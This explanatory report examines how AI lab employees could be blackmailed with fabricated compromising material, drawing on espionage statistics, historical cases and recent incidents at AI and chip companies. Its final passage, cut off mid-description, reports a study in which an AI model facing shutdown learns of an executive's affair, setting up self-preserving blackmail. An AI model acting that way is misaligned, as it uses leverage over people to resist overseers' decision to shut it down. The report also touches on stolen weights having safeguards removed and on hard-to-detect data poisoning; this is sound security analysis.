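# Blackmail of AI Lab Staff with Fabricated Material: How Large the Risk Is and How Well Labs Are Protected

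## What could a coerced AI lab employee be made to do?

Blackmail of AI lab staff is the use of threats to make people who work on advanced AI models misuse their jobs. A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Some of its employees can copy those models, some know how to build them, and some help decide whether to release them to the public. Spies and criminals have long threatened people in such positions, but they usually needed a real secret. Software that generates realistic pictures, speech, video and documents now lets them threaten people who have no such secret.

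In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI lab receives a video from a stranger that shows her in a hotel bed with a man she has met twice at conferences. The encounter never happened, but the face and voice in the video are hers. The sender threatens to send the video to her husband, her manager and a journalist unless she does one small thing at work, which the sender will specify later.

The video is compromising material, meaning images, recordings, messages or records whose release would harm the person they show or concern. It is also fabricated material because it shows something that did not happen. That term covers generated, edited and planted items. The demand is coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening harm rather than by paying, persuading or deceiving them. If the sender had claimed to have a video that did not exist, the demand would be bluff extortion.

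An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises, information or decisions, so the engineer was already one before the message came. Security specialists disagree about this usage. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) adopted a similarly broad definition in May 2023 and extended it to people who used to have access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI systems, keeps the narrower sense of a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and points out that the new British wording makes everyone an insider. The broad sense works better for blackmail with fabricated material, because the engineer has betrayed nobody and the lab needs a word for her that does not imply she has.

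### The coerced insider and the others

*Secure your team*, guidance from the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), sorts insiders by intent. Coerced insiders act because they fear negative consequences, for example after a threat to their family. Incentivised insiders act for personal benefit, typically a bribe. Naive insiders do harm because someone has tricked them. Seeded insiders are plants who take the job to exploit it. Self-initiated insiders join honestly and later use their access for their own purposes.

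Insiders motivated by ideology can act on their own initiative or respond to a recruiter. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, gives the example of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade. Cuba recruited her through her opposition to US policy in Central America. Insiders can also have mixed motives. Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI, claimed to have done it purely for money, but people who knew him suspected he had other reasons.

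Unlike a bribed or planted engineer, a coerced engineer wants the arrangement to end. Her interests match her employer's as long as she believes the lab will help her, but not once she expects it to suspend her before looking into what happened. That is why NZSIS recommends confidential, non-punitive ways to report a concern and a culture without blame. CREST's *Ten top tips on insider risk*, a British security research centre's summary of Paul Martin's 2024 textbook, likewise favours helping people with their problems over punishing them at the first sign of trouble. This advice rests more on practitioners' judgement than on measured effects, and Martin and Mercer concede that much of personnel security has thin empirical support. Still, the reasoning is stronger for coerced insiders than for any other kind, because the others aren't looking for a way out.

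Blackmail with fabricated material also fits poorly with the usual model of how insider threats develop. In the model NZSIS uses, a person with certain predispositions goes through stressful events and starts behaving in concerning ways, and the organisation makes things worse by responding clumsily. NZSIS claims that insider threats never emerge without some early warning. But the engineer in the invented case has no relevant predisposition, and the whole stressful event took place on Sunday evening. A lab that had watched her for years would have learned nothing useful. The lab can still observe her behaviour over the next few days and control how it reacts if she comes forward.

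She has little time to do so. RAND describes adversaries who create their own leverage by talking someone into a minor illegitimate act, then threatening to report it unless the person continues. A fake video can also be used to pressure someone into that first act. If the engineer complies once, the blackmailer has evidence of a real breach, and proving the video false will hardly help her.

### What an employee may hold

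What the "one small thing" turns out to be depends on her job.

An employee with access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, might be made to copy them. Whoever holds a copy can run the model. RAND argues for protecting weights above everything else because they combine all the expensive ingredients, including data, computing power and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND put the cost of running such a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, though it might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights. Nobody would monitor or restrict how the thief used the model. The thief could also remove its safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report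 2026*, and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company.

An employee coerced into stealing model weights would only have to succeed once. A coercer with a complete copy no longer needs the employee, at least until the lab trains a better model, and the lab cannot take the copy back. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counts at least one and perhaps two permanent leaks of leading models, which turned up online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft as of December 2025.

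A coerced employee would find it difficult to steal a frontier model's weights. They take up terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block than a stolen document, and most work with a model does not require full read access to its weights. Many employees could not hand over the weights however frightened they were. A coercer might instead settle for help with one stage of a larger attack. NZSIS lists facilitating unauthorised access to buildings, systems or people as a separate category of insider act.

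Besides copying a model, a coerced employee could use it on the blackmailer's behalf. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use (2026)* lists misuse by employees and contractors with privileged access among the threats from models that a lab runs internally. The blackmailer would benefit from such misuse only until the employee stopped or the lab cut off access. An insider could also tamper with a model, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that changes made through poisoned training data are difficult to detect afterwards.

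An engineer who knows how the lab trains its models could instead be made to reveal its algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make its models better. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes in this category model design, data preparation, the training that follows the first large run, and techniques for running the finished model cheaply. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a rival who obtained several years' worth could skip a great deal of work.

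Stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", in the words of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whereas stolen insights give the capacity to build models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. A thief who had learned the technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more usable. Exploiting a training method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, and a thief without them can do little except sell the method.

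Whether a coerced employee can pass on an insight in one act depends on the insight. A full training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but other ideas fit into a few sentences, including some of the most valuable. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party. Insights also become outdated, some within weeks and others over years, so a coercer who wants to keep pace with a lab needs a source who keeps talking. This makes know-how the most likely target of long-running coercion. A conversation may leave no log for a security team to inspect, and employees who resign can still reveal what they remember after losing their access.

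The lab cannot make anyone unlearn an insight they have heard. It can only wait for the insight to lose its value as newer methods replace it or others discover it independently. How often any of this happens is unknown. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human-intelligence threats highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability, but these ratings don't measure how often such attacks have occurred.

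Finally, she might work on testing and so have a part in safety decisions, the judgements that govern how a model is tested, restricted, released or withheld. The people involved in these decisions include the tester who reports whether a model gives real help to hackers, the specialist who sets which requests it refuses, and the executive who decides whether a worrying result should delay a launch. Neither RAND report covers this kind of access, since both are about theft. The closest match in the NZSIS guidance is a category called process corruption, which includes using coercive methods to manipulate people's attitudes or behaviour.

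A blackmailer could coerce an employee into influencing the lab's safety decisions. The blackmailer might want a safeguard loosened, a warning played down or a product released early, while a rival might want the lab's model delayed for another month. Sometimes a single act would be enough, if one person's approval decides the matter. More often, several people weigh in and later tests revisit the question, so the employee would have to keep pushing for the same outcome. Such pressure is hard to recognise because safety staff often disagree honestly, and a paragraph that a tester softened out of fear reads much like a sincere one.

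A lab can reverse some of the damage. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, restore a filter, or release what it wrongly withheld. But it cannot undo what people did with the model in the meantime, or recall weights once they are published. The lab would also have to review every other judgement the employee took part in.

### Who might make the threat

States could use a coerced employee in more ways than anyone else. A government with its own chips and engineers would want insights, while one without them could still use stolen weights, and either might prefer to sabotage a rival's model. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets highest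 for importance. (Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security, which it discloses.) States can also make threats that others cannot, because they can jail people or reach relatives who live within their borders. Russia has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Martin and Mercer consider insiders whom a hostile state or an organised crime group recruits and directs to be potentially the most harmful.

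Criminals want money, and a gang could get it by selling stolen weights, demanding a ransom for keeping them private, or running the model without safeguards for fraud and hacking. A training method would be less useful to the gang, except as something to sell. Many blackmailers would not care that the target works in AI and would just ask for cash. Extortion also doesn't take much sophistication. RAND observes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten violence.

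Competitors have the computing power and staff to use a rival's insights immediately, and they benefit when its launch is delayed. But coercion is probably their least attractive option, because they can legally offer a job to an engineer whose know-how they want, without risking prison. The engineer would still be obliged to keep the old employer's secrets.

The employee may never find out which of these she is dealing with. RAND stresses that an adversary can pose as almost anyone and claim whatever goals suit the target. A foreign intelligence service could present itself as a petty blackmailer who wants a harmless-looking favour. The employee therefore cannot reliably judge how much is at stake from the sender's apparent identity or the size of the first request.

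### What the threat can rest on

Fabricated sexual images or videos threaten a person's standing with family, friends and the public, but they don't particularly threaten the lab. An employer that learns of the video in the invented case has little reason to doubt the engineer's loyalty and can support her without harming itself. Her position is still awkward because parts of the story are true. She does know the man, and she was at those conferences.

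A blackmailer can use a cloned voice, a synthetic imitation of a particular person's speech, to fabricate a recording in which an employee seems to admit to something or to abuse someone. An attacker can also clone a manager's voice to ask for a password, but an employee who falls for that is a deceived insider rather than a coerced one.

Forged messages and records can make an employee appear to have committed a crime or a breach of trust, such as passing secrets to a rival in a chat or taking a payment from a foreign official. If the lab believes them, the employee could lose their job and perhaps their freedom. Someone targeted with a fake sexual video can go to the security team for help, but someone facing forged proof of a leak has to report it to the people responsible for catching leakers, and may well stay quiet.

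A file planted on an employee's phone or laptop can be entirely genuine, such as a confidential document that belongs to the lab. Only the implication that the employee put it there is false. Tests for generated or edited content would find nothing wrong with the file, so an investigator would have to establish how it reached the device and who else could have had access.

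## How often has blackmail produced spies?

Blackmail has produced few of the spies who have been caught. The best public evidence comes from a database of Americans who have spied against their own country since 1947, kept by the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, counted 209 such spies. Coercion was the main motive for five of them (2.4%), all of whom started before 1980.

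The 2.4% figure is the share of known spies who acted mainly because of a threat. A lab needs to know how likely its employees are to face a threat and how likely they are to give in, and it can't work out either from this figure.

### How PERSEREC counted

Most people in the database were convicted of espionage, or of attempting or conspiring to commit it. The rest include people who killed themselves before their trial ended, pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, or were never tried despite clear evidence, such as defectors and officials whose agencies let them retire. Prosecutors now often charge people with acting as unregistered foreign agents, which is easier to prove than espionage. PERSEREC includes them if there is evidence that they collected information for a foreign power and passed it on or meant to.

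The researchers took their facts mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories, and looked for missing details in agencies' classified files. Over the years, several coders coded the cases using a shared codebook. When a person seemed to have several motives, the coders ranked them as primary, secondary or tertiary. Herbig calls this ranking subjective because the coders relied on written sources and did not interview the spies. Spies in custody also tend to describe their own motives favorably.

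The table groups people by when they began spying. The first number in each cell is how many people had the motive at all, and the second is how many had it as their only or main motive.

| Motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 / 30 | 58 / 47 | 37 / 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 17 / 15 | 18 / 13 | 30 / 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 / 12 | 22 / 5 | 20 / 10 |
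| Ingratiation | 6 / 5 | 12 / 7 | 22 / 7 |
| Coercion | 7 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Thrills | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 5 / 0 |
| Recognition | 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 18 / 1 |

Money was the main motive for almost half of the 209. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause ahead of the United States, was the main motive for a quarter, and a grievance, usually about work, for 13%. Coercion played at least some part for 11 people, about 5%. That works out at 10% of those who started before 1980 and 3% of those who started later. (Some of Herbig's published percentages are lower because they are shares of all motives rather than of people. Money appears as 28% of motives since 1990, but 37 of the 67 people had it.)

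Ingratiation, the wish to please a spouse, friend, lover or handler, became more common as a motive while coercion became less common. The later group includes Donald Keyser, a senior State Department official who had a secret relationship with a Taiwanese intelligence officer. "All you need to do is ask," he wrote to her. Keyser said that nobody had blackmailed him but admitted that they could have. The Taiwanese officers apparently had no need to, since he was already eager to help, and an intelligence service that threatens a willing source risks losing them.

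### What changed after 2008

*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), an earlier report in the same series, covered 173 people and included the same five whose main motive was coercion. PERSEREC then added 36 people, and its coders didn't identify coercion as the main motive for any of them, so the share fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. The published share of people in the earliest group who acted from coercion alone fell from 9% to 6%, but only because the reports used different denominators. Both counted the same four people, but the earlier report divided by the 43 people in that group with a single motive, and the later one divided by all 68.

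The shares of the other motives changed much more. In the 2008 report, 17 of the 37 people who had started spying since 1990 acted mainly from divided loyalties and ten mainly for money. By 2017 the group had grown to 67, of whom 24 acted mainly from divided loyalties and 25 mainly for money. Cases take years to come to light, so shares in the newest group are evidently unstable.

PERSEREC had also broadened its definition of espionage. The 2017 report covers leaks to the press, illegal exports and theft of trade secrets as well as passing national secrets to a foreign government, which made up 95% of cases in the 1980s but 78% after 1990. Someone who ships restricted equipment abroad for profit is an unlikely blackmail victim, so including such people lowers the share of coerced spies even if blackmailers are as active as before.

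### Did blackmail really decline?

Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. After the Iron Curtain fell, communist governments could no longer threaten people's relatives behind it, and the threat to expose someone as gay lost force as American law and attitudes changed. Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains the timing. Coercion was already not a main motive for any of the 74 people who started spying in the 1980s, yet the Berlin Wall stood until November 1989, and Herbig says these pressures largely disappeared in the 1990s.

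Part of the answer may be that the Soviet Union had plenty of volunteers, whom it didn't need to blackmail. About two thirds of the Americans who began spying in the 1980s volunteered, up from about half before 1980. It therefore makes sense to look only at spies whom a foreign intelligence service recruited, leaving out volunteers and people whom friends or relatives drew in. By the 2008 report's figures, there were 24 such recruits before 1980. If all five coerced spies were among them, as seems likely, coercion was the main motive for about one in five.

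That rate is far more worrying than 2.4%, and it is more relevant to a lab employee whom a foreign service has singled out. But foreign services recruited ten Americans in the 1980s and, judging by the percentages in the 2017 report, about 16 since 1990, and none of these roughly 26 people acted mainly from coercion. At the earlier rate, about five would have. So blackmail seems to have become rarer among known American spies, and the growing number of volunteers can't fully explain the decline.

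### Counts from outside the American spy cases

The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), the British agency that the NPSA replaced in 2023, published an *Insider Data Collection Study* in 2013. It covered just over 120 British cases from government and private companies, including fraud and sabotage as well as leaks and spying. In 76% of cases, the insider acted on their own initiative after joining. In 15%, outsiders recruited or exploited an existing employee, and in 6% the insider took the job in order to abuse it.

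Blackmail victims would belong in the 15%, together with people who took bribes or wanted to help a friend. CPNI did not count blackmail victims separately, and its later guidance on insider threats during the pandemic also grouped these cases together, warning of employees "being coerced or recruited by a third party" (CPNI, 2021). The 15% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the share of blackmail cases in that sample.

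The figure is similar in an American collection of cases, where outsiders had recruited or induced 157 malicious insiders, 14% of the total, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017). The agreement is partly luck, since the two studies sorted their cases differently. "Induced" also covers much more than threats.

Neither figure shows what coerced employees did. CPNI's *Insider misuse of IT systems* (2013) gives no numbers, but it reports that criminal and terrorist groups had coerced employees with important access into looking up people or facilities that interested the groups. Such a lookup takes little time, resembles ordinary work, and is much closer to the "one small thing" in the invented engineer's case than to the theft of an entire model.

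At least one European officer has described being coerced into spying well after the Cold War. In 2019, an Estonian court sentenced Deniss Metsavas, an army major, to more than 15 years in prison for spying for Russian military intelligence. He told the journalist Michael Weiss, in *The Atlantic*, that after he spent a night with a woman in the Russian city of Smolensk in 2007, men told him she was accusing him of rape, and he agreed to cooperate to avoid prosecution. He later accepted money, and his handlers drew in his father as well. Metsavas has an obvious interest in presenting himself as a victim, and one case can't establish how common such coercion is, but his account suggests that this kind of recruitment continued after the Soviet Union ended.

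### Four cases

Three cases from the Cold War and one from before the First World War give some idea of what numbers like these can miss.

John Vassall was a clerk in the naval attaché's office at the British embassy in Moscow. He was gay, and sex between men was then a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. In 1954 the KGB, the Soviet security service, arranged a party, got him drunk and photographed him with several men. Its officers showed him the pictures the following year and threatened to expose him. He gave them documents in Moscow and kept doing so after returning to the Admiralty in London, until police arrested him in September 1962.

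Blackmail started Vassall's spying, but fear alone probably doesn't explain why he continued for seven years. The Soviets also paid him, which made it easier to continue. He lived well beyond a junior clerk's salary, and the judge who sentenced him to 18 years named greed among Vassall's motives. A coder who had to choose one main motive could have defended either blackmail or money, but PERSEREC's coders didn't have to classify him because he was British.

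Roy Rhodes, an American army sergeant, ran the motor pool at the US embassy in Moscow. After a drunken party around Christmas 1951, he woke up beside a Soviet woman. Some weeks later she told him she was pregnant, and two men, one claiming to be her brother, pressed him for help. Rhodes, who had a wife and child, gave the men information and took a few thousand dollars from them. It is still unknown whether the woman was pregnant, and Soviet intelligence may have staged the whole affair.

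A Soviet defector exposed Rhodes, who testified in 1957 at the trial of Rudolf Abel, an undercover Soviet officer in New York. According to a Soviet message produced at the trial, Rhodes had been recruited with compromising material, but his signed receipts and handwritten reports now tied him to the service. So the pregnancy only had to be believable for a few weeks, until Rhodes had committed a real crime.

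Joseph Alsop, one of the best-known newspaper columnists in the United States and strongly anti-Soviet, refused to spy for the KGB. In early 1957, the KGB photographed him with a man in a Moscow hotel room and tried to recruit him. He went to the American ambassador, who helped him leave the country. Alsop wrote a full account for the CIA and kept attacking the Soviet Union in his column. Years later someone mailed the photographs to several prominent people in Washington, but no newspaper published them.

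Alsop's honesty did him some harm, because J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, obtained the story and shared it with senior officials. Alsop had to live with knowing that powerful people in his own government held the same secret as the KGB. Unlike Vassall, though, he kept his career and his freedom. As a journalist, he had no security clearance to lose. A government employee in his position would probably have lost their job.

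Alfred Redl may not have been blackmailed. He was a colonel who had helped to run counterintelligence for the Austro-Hungarian army, and he sold its secrets to Russia for years. When his superiors found out in 1913, officers left him alone with a pistol and he shot himself, so no court examined his motives. Historians who have worked through the surviving evidence, including John Schindler and the Austrian researchers Verena Moritz and Hannes Leidinger, doubt the popular story that Russian agents discovered he was gay and blackmailed him. They think he spied for money, and he received and spent a great deal of it.

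Even so, in 1950 the director of the CIA presented the popular version of Redl's story to a Senate committee as proof that gay officials were a security risk, and the committee's report helped to justify excluding gay people from US government posts. A motive that is easy to imagine can be recorded on very little evidence, so a count of blackmail cases can include false ones as well as miss real ones.

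### How far the low figure can be trusted

PERSEREC can only count spies who have been discovered, and Herbig considers it safe to assume that there are others. The true share of coerced spies could therefore be above or below 2.4%. It is higher if coerced spies are harder to catch than the rest, and they may be, because they need not show the sudden wealth or open resentment that makes colleagues suspicious. But a frightened person may also behave oddly or confess, which would make coerced spies easier to catch. Tips from defectors helped to expose both Vassall and Rhodes, and a defector is as likely to know about a coerced spy as about a greedy one.

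Mistakes about motive could also skew the figure. Some spies may falsely claim that they were coerced in order to get a shorter sentence, which would make the figure too high. Others may say they spied for money because they want to protect a secret that never came out, which would make it too low. When a case starts with a threat and continues with payments, as Vassall's did, coders are likely to miss that coercion came first. The 11 people for whom coercion played any part are therefore probably a better guide than the five for whom it was the first motive.

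A more serious gap is that the data omit people who refused, like Alsop. They never became spies, so leaving them out does not distort the share of spies who acted under threat, but it hides how often people make such threats and how often the threats work. The data can't show whether five coerced spies resulted from ten threats, half of which worked, or from 500 threats, of which one in a hundred did. Judging from the coerced spies alone would therefore overstate how often blackmail works and understate how often it is tried.

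Employers may never hear about many of the attempts. For the behavioural study *Economic Espionage*, the American non-profit research organisation MITRE sent employees three messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more blatant than the one before. At most 39% reported them. These messages gave the employees nothing to be ashamed of. Someone who receives an intimate video of themselves has more reason to keep quiet, although they may also be more alarmed and more aware that they need help. A lab therefore can't conclude from a lack of reports that nobody has tried to blackmail its staff.

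The people in the database also differ from AI lab staff because most had been screened for a security clearance, a process meant to keep out anyone who looked open to pressure. Herbig found that 126 of the 173 people in the 2008 report held a clearance or had held one earlier. If that screening worked at all, a company that screens less should expect more of its employees to be vulnerable, and the historical figure would be too low for a lab.

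PERSEREC counts only American citizens, while frontier labs hire from all over the world. This leaves out many spies. A much wider count by the Cato Institute (2021), a think tank in Washington, identified 1,485 people who had spied for states or companies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, compared with PERSEREC's 67 for roughly the same period. Some lab employees will have relatives whom a foreign state can reach. This, too, suggests that the figure is too low for a lab, but there is some evidence against it. Of the 67 Americans who began spying since 1990, 31 had relatives abroad, and coercion was not the main motive for any of them.

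Finally, these cases come from a time when blackmailers needed a real incident, even if they had to stage it. The KGB had to bring Vassall to a party, supply the other men and hide a camera, all in a city that it controlled. Rhodes had in fact woken up beside the woman. Forgery was possible, and a fake sex video of an American diplomat circulated in Russia as early as 2009, but convincing material took skill and effort. An intelligence service could therefore threaten only people it had caught in a compromising situation. The number of past cases almost certainly understates how many people blackmailers could threaten once convincing forgeries are easy to make. The share of targets who give in might fall, however, since someone who has done nothing wrong has less to admit when asking for help.

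## Who has targeted staff at AI and chip companies?

Foreign governments have apparently followed, courted and deceived people who work in or around AI, but none of the best-documented cases from 2024 to 2026 involves blackmail. Five of these cases come closest to the threat against the invented engineer. One ended in a conviction. Two are heading for trial, so the prosecutors' claims are still unproven. The evidence for the fourth comes from a security company, and for the fifth from press reports about secret American intelligence.

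### The engineers at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took company secrets without anyone threatening him, as far as the court record shows. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice, the secrets covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. He sought information about computing infrastructure rather than model weights.

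Ding's apparent motives were money and ambition. While Google was still paying him, a Beijing start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China. He also prepared an application to a government programme in Shanghai for attracting experts. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He was a self-initiated insider, as the New Zealand guidance uses the term.

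The OpenAI case is undecided. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Security cameras showed him near the room on several dates, according to the complaint, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. The meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and OpenAI's dealings with governments.

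Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI that September. They say many of these touch on possible trade secrets. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that OpenAI has found no proof that he took source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

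Nobody has charged Alfozan with espionage. Prosecutors allege in a court filing that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project back home and wrote in May, "Saudi needs you more then the US!" The filing is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

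Alfozan's defence says the government has admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent, while prosecutors say their investigation isn't finished (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026, relaying CNBC's reporting). A judge granted him release on a $1 million bond in late November, and prosecutors have since asked the court to send him back to jail (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

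Even the prosecution's version contains no threat. It describes a job offer and generous help from a government. This fits the American spy data, in which money and loyalty are far more common motives than fear. A state that buys plane tickets for someone's family could also put pressure on that family, but neither side is reported to have suggested that this happened.

Uren (2026), in *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*, notes that the recorder's circuit board sells for $13.90 and calls the alleged attempt almost comically amateur. The lack of skill is some comfort, but the range of things a lab has to defend is less reassuring. If the allegation is true, an engineer with no place in those meetings collected dozens of recordings with cheap equipment. A frightened employee could do something similar without accessing a model, and doing so would feel like a small favour.

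### The files on Palantir's staff

Igor D'iu, a Russian man indicted by a federal grand jury in November 2026, allegedly spent months watching employees of a Californian technology and defence company. The indictment doesn't name the company, but the description fits Palantir, whose data-analysis software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the court papers.

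D'iu's handlers allegedly recruited him over Telegram and paid him $45,000 in cash. They sent him profiles of employees, including an executive, listing home addresses, career histories, relatives' names, and notes on each person's "strengths and weaknesses". He checked who lived at the addresses and photographed laptop screens in cafés near the office. He also carried equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby. It is unclear from the filings whether they collected any.

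On 3 September D'iu followed a female employee of the company for nearly 30 miles, running a red light as she tried to get away. She called the emergency number and drove to the police. Her call started the investigation, and the company's security footage helped by showing his rented car outside the office on earlier days. When officers first contacted him, D'iu said he had wanted to ask her on a date.

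A list of someone's relatives and weaknesses would be useful to a blackmailer, but also to a recruiter, a burglar, or someone who only meant to frighten people. The charges don't establish what the list was for. Officials favour intimidation as the explanation. Miller reports in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* that the US attorney in San Francisco described an operation "to target and harass employees" because of the company's help to Ukraine, and that a Justice Department official called it attempted intimidation. But nobody is known to have sent the employees a demand. Without one, this was at most preparation for coercion, or an attempt to make working for the company unpleasant.

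D'iu was also cheap to hire and easy to replace. The FBI sees the case as part of a Russian practice of hiring "disposable agents" for work abroad. A service that hires this way loses little when the police catch one agent, so it can compile files on many employees instead of a few.

### The impersonated Anthropic employee

In February 2026, someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on military uses of the company's model Claude. The security firm Proofpoint attributes the email to a hacking group it calls TA419, which it links to China based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. From July the group also posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and as a former State Department economist, according to Stan (2026),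 in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*.

These emails invited experts to join an invented policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to trick the experts into giving up their passwords. The group approached fewer than ten people. Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than steal technology, and Stan doesn't mention any account that the group broke into.

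The hackers in this case targeted people at think tanks, universities and law firms, not Anthropic's staff, and only used an Anthropic employee's name. They relied on deception and threatened nobody. But they did fabricate messages from a real person at a frontier lab, at least one of them on a sensitive subject. A forged email about military work might have served as compromising material if someone had wanted to embarrass the employee instead of deceiving the analyst.

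### The head of Nvidia

In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had sent phishing emails to its employees' work and personal addresses. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed technical support and attached a file containing malware. OpenAI said the attempt failed and that its security systems blocked the emails sent to work accounts.

The spying is an allegation. According to the *Times*, American intelligence had determined that China's Ministry of State Security recruited the woman to collect information on Huang. The alleged aims were to learn about American AI chips and possibly to get Nvidia to push harder for Chinese access to them. Gooding (2026) reports in *Nvidia investigates Chinese Spy Claims after CEO Jensen Huang admits affair* that Trump administration officials had circulated a memo about her in the spring.

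China denies the accusations and calls them a smear. Nvidia's board has opened an independent inquiry, though it says it has "no reason to believe" that the affair compromised national security or company secrets. Mollman (2026), in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*, adds that no public evidence shows Huang knew of the woman's alleged role or knowingly acted for China. Huang had argued for years that American companies should be allowed to compete there, so his views on exports don't show whether she influenced him.

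No report claims that anyone threatened Huang. If the American assessment is right, the operation relied on affection, and Chinese intelligence could have threatened to expose the affair later if affection had failed. Huang removed most of that leverage by telling his staff and his board about the affair, although a blackmailer could still use any private messages or pictures.

Disclosure also made Huang's marriage international news, and journalists began re-examining everything he had said about China. He kept his job, however, and a spokesperson said that he would continue to lead the company "without interruption". An ordinary engineer couldn't count on the same treatment, because few boards would find an engineer as hard to replace. The disclosure also wasn't the voluntary kind that labs hope for from staff, because a newspaper was already publishing the story.

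### Threats to people within a government's reach

The Palantir files allegedly listed employees' relatives, but none of the five cases includes a reported threat against a relative. Most well-documented threats against relatives involve dissidents and fugitives.

One case concerns a former official from the Chinese city of Wuhan who was living in New Jersey. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government flew his elderly father to the United States to press him to come home. Someone later left a note at his house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. He stayed in the United States, and in June 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men for their parts in the campaign.

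Students have described milder versions. Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America for its 2024 report *On My Campus, I Am Afraid*. Almost a third said that Chinese officials had harassed their families to stop the students criticising the government, including by threatening to take away relatives' passports, jobs or pensions. Amnesty was looking for students with such experiences, so the share is weak evidence about Chinese students in general. AI labs recruit from the same universities, and the same threats would work just as well for a demand about a student's later job.

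In the closest precedent at a technology company, agents threatened the employee herself rather than her relatives. In September 2021, Russian agents came to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to get an app removed or go to prison, the *Washington Post* reported in March 2022. Supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made the app to coordinate protest votes. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, but the agents came to her room there. Within hours, Google had stopped offering the app in Russia, and so had Apple, whose representative in Moscow had been through something similar.

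This was outright coercion, and it changed what two of the world's largest companies did with a product. It succeeded even though the executive had her employer's help. Staff can take away much of a shameful video's force by telling their employer about it, but doing so does not reduce a threat of prison. A lab that wants to protect staff from a foreign government therefore needs to consider where staff and their relatives are, as well as how to make it easy for staff to speak up.

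### Threats from AI models

AI models have also threatened people, so far mainly in simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, they gave a model the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model then read emails showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

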